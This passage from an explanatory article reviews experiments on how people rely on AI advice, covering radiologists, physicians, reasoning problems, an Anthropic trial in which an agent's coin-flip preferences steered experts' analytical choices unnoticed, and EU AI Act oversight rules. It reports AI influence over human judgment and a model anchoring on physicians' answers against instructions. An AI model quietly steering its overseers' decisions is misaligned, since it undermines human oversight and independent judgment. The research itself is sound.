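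These physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. In the answer-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physicians consulted the model, and fell in 12. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), other physicians who answered first corrected between 35.4 and 47.2 percent of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions. The radiologists saw only a probability and a triangle, so a fuller explanation may help people move away from their first answer, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

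Answer-first work creates a new problem when the AI can see the person's answer. The physicians pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case, and the model sometimes seemed to anchor on them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of answer-first cases, compared with 3 percent of advice-first cases. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Having the model produce its analysis before it receives the physician's answer would avoid the problem.

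Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants with access to OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether and when to consult it. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random. In the first experiment, people without the AI were right 45.8 percent of the time. People with access to it were right 71.0 percent of the time when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

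Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But as in the 2022 experiments, participants had some reason to trust the AI, because an ordinary chatbot isn't designed to give wrong answers to half of the problems.

The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per problem. Among those who consulted the AI, the time limit did not increase the share who followed wrong answers (72.3 percent with the limit and 74.6 percent without it). This differs from the result with the alien puzzles, perhaps because consulting a chatbot takes up some of the 30 seconds. The limit did make it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the AI under time pressure, they rejected its wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than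 without pressure.

The third experiment offered some people 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and told them after every problem whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the AI, this raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 percent and the acceptance of right ones from 87.6 to 92.2 percent, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more sceptical. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback also gave people a chance to learn that the AI was often wrong, but many real reviewers learn the correct answer much later, if at all.

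### Gains on wrong advice and losses on right advice

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the interventions whose results can be divided in this way.

| Intervention | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first work, X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | +4 | −2 |
| Three forcing designs, meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | +19 | about −5 |
| Pay and feedback, reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | +15 | +13 |
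| 30-second limit, reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | −11 | −14 |

Pay and feedback improved accuracy with both kinds of advice, but they also raised the accuracy of people working without the AI, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. Much of the benefit may have come from people solving the problems better themselves. The time limit lowered accuracy with both kinds of advice, perhaps because people solved the problems less well themselves.

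Answer-first work and the forcing designs help people when the AI is wrong but hurt them when it is right. As with extra time, their overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. For the meals, the forcing designs raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21 percent of cases. The AI was wrong in 25 percent, close to that threshold, so overall accuracy barely changed. For the X-rays, the threshold is about 33 percent, although the estimates behind it are imprecise.

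The X-ray AI was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. At that rate, having radiologists answer before seeing its advice would be worthwhile only if catching one of the AI's errors mattered about eight times as much as overriding one of its correct answers. That might be true of life-threatening findings, but the order made little difference there. When the AI flagged a critical finding, radiologists reported it in 67 percent of cases if they saw the advice first and 65 percent if they answered first. Most of the anchoring was on less serious findings, where the figures were 76 and 65 percent.

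## Whether human reviewers correct AI judgments enough

Getting people to depart from an AI's answers more often is useful only if they currently do so too rarely, and researchers disagree about whether they do. In some experiments people override an AI that is more accurate than they are, while in others they adopt answers from one that is nearly always wrong.

### Evidence that people adjust too much

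Collins argues that people anchor on AI advice too weakly more often than too strongly. He cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 370 results from 106 studies. It found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks.

That result alone doesn't show that people adjust too much, because they might have overridden a good AI or followed a bad one. Collins adds that in most statistical prediction tasks the AI is more accurate than the person, so people would have done better to copy it. He suspects that if the AI in the 2022 experiments had really been 85 percent accurate, we would now be discussing why people didn't follow it more.

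He also reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts. Among those who chose the model, people who could move each forecast by up to 10 points were about as accurate as the model, while those who could change ten of the forecasts made them worse.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some images alone and others with the AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They did better when they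 saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The radiologists moved their own probability estimates toward the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when those predictions were highly confident and got worse when they were uncertain. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an essay in The Atlantic, attributes the result to doctors not knowing when to defer to the AI, and notes that they often overrode its confident predictions.

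Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model similar to that of Rastogi and colleagues. They estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. For one patient, the X-ray favours disease by 4 to 1, and the clinical history favours no disease by 6 to 1. A radiologist who combines the two should put the odds at 3 to 2 against disease. An AI that has seen only the X-ray also reports 4 to 1 in favour. If it relies on the same features of the image as the radiologist, its prediction adds no evidence and should not change the radiologist's odds. But suppose the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence and gives it an exponent of only 0.5, so that it counts as 2 to 1. The odds become 4 to 3 in favour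 of disease, and the diagnosis is wrong.

A radiologist who counts the same evidence twice, once in their own judgment and again in the AI's prediction, can underweight the AI and still move too far toward it. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting were the only mistake, AI predictions would always improve diagnoses, because radiologists would still adjust in the right direction, only too little. Double counting, however, can make the predictions harmful. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

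Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published a trial in which experts hardly resisted advice from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself rather than only answering questions about them. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect.

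The participants used Claude Code, a coding agent, to work out whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the four analytical decisions they faced along the way, each with two defensible options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
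- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment;
- assess only the farms that had enrolled, or the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, which participants did not know. The agent made the best honest case for its option but was instructed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

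Participants often had no view of their own to defend. On 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. When participants had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their diagnoses, but their AI gave them no arguments.

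When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the analytical decisions affect the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based on the agent's assigned preferences were correct for 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

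The agent argued for an option, so some participants may have changed their minds because the arguments were good, not because they anchored on its choice. Separating persuasion from anchoring would require another group whose agent named an option without defending it. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The trial therefore measures how much the agent influenced people, but it can't show that they adjusted less than the evidence warranted.

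The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants were new to the subject of farming. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun. The late registration weakens the borderline results more than the 86 percent figure, which is too far from chance to depend much on the choice of analysis.

Removing the agent's assigned preferences would not have made it neutral. KIberblick describes a check in which an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Analysts who work separately with the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

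#### Better analyses, but whose decisions?

Work done with the agent also seems to have been better in some respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 6 percent of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The comparison is weak, however, because the group without AI was 11 people who had chosen not to use it, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The percentages then correspond to about 3 of 50 people with AI and 6 of 11 without, and people who avoid AI may differ from the rest in skill or in how they work.

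Expertise may protect people from an agent's errors but not from its preferences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of it but more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, both options were valid, so experts had no errors to find, and IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

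### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reviewer can also decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

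The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and in the others people had to request it. The effect was about the same.

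Without payment, people with AI answered 9.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. The advice must therefore have replaced correct answers as well as admissions of not knowing. In experiment 2, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

In experiment 3, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised accuracy with AI from 11 to 16 percent. People with AI who were offered payment would still have lost about 6 cents per question on average, because they were wrong 76 percent of the time, compared with a loss of about half a cent for people without AI.

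Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had selected questions the AI would fail. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right, and paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. Answering was reasonable given that confidence, and their mistake was being so confident. Collins raises the same difficulty about the 2022 experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

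### The same mark under two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece for automation bias. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the study was meant to test the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI. They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

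When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. When the suggestion was too harsh, Goulas and colleagues report a gap 22 percent larger under the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14 percent. The two estimates should be close in a randomised experiment, so the true effect could well be smaller than 22 percent.

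Both averages are large compared with the difference between them. A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would have been 3 points off, so teachers on average removed only about half of the error, whichever label they saw. Anchoring could account for much of the error that remained under both labels, and automation bias for the extra error under the AI label. No group graded without a suggestion, though, so some of the remaining error may be disagreement about what the work deserved.

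The researchers attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague, even when the suggested grade was too harsh.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how good the advice was. Agarwal and colleagues used an AI that outperformed most of the people it advised, so giving its advice too little weight led to worse decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost always wrong, and Goulas and colleagues used only wrong suggestions. Experiments like the last two give people almost no good advice to reject, so they can reveal over-reliance but hardly any under-reliance.

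Anthropic's trial had no correct answer, so there was no way to calculate the best weight to give the agent's advice. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore have no meaning there, but the agent's influence still matters if an organisation hired the expert for their own judgment. A reviewer who checks only for errors would approve either option and not notice that the agent had chosen it.

People also differ in what they know or think before they get advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, usually after giving their own estimate first. The analysts, by contrast, often had no position when the agent gave its advice, and on 39 percent of decisions they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. People must also have had little basis for their own answers to many of the film questions.

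However, reviewers who have their own evidence may still not correct an AI's judgment enough. The teachers had everything they needed to work out the fair grade, but corrected only about half of the error. The radiologists had clinical histories that the AI lacked, but they also counted the X-ray twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's. Reviewers improve on an AI's judgment by adding what it missed, so they need to know which of their evidence it has already used.

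### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that grade students, screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

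These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates, reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including grading, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act as adopted in 2024 placed much diagnostic software in the second group.

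The experiment by Goulas and colleagues is the most directly relevant to Article 14 because it concerns grading, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. The teachers were free to override the suggested grade and had the information to do so, yet they only partly corrected many of the errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could give them every ability the article lists and they could still correct too little.

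Being aware of the bias may not reduce it much either. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found that warning people in advance did not weaken anchoring in ordinary estimation tasks. In Anthropic's trial, few participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so an overseer's own account may be poor evidence of how much they relied on the system. Most data analysis like that in the trial would fall outside the high-risk rules, so the trial bears on Article 14 only by analogy.

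Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and a warning about automation bias could lead them to give it even less. The duty to help overseers understand a system's abilities as well as its limits is more relevant to them.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. A second person can catch a mistake the first missed, but both start from the system's proposed match, so both may anchor on it.
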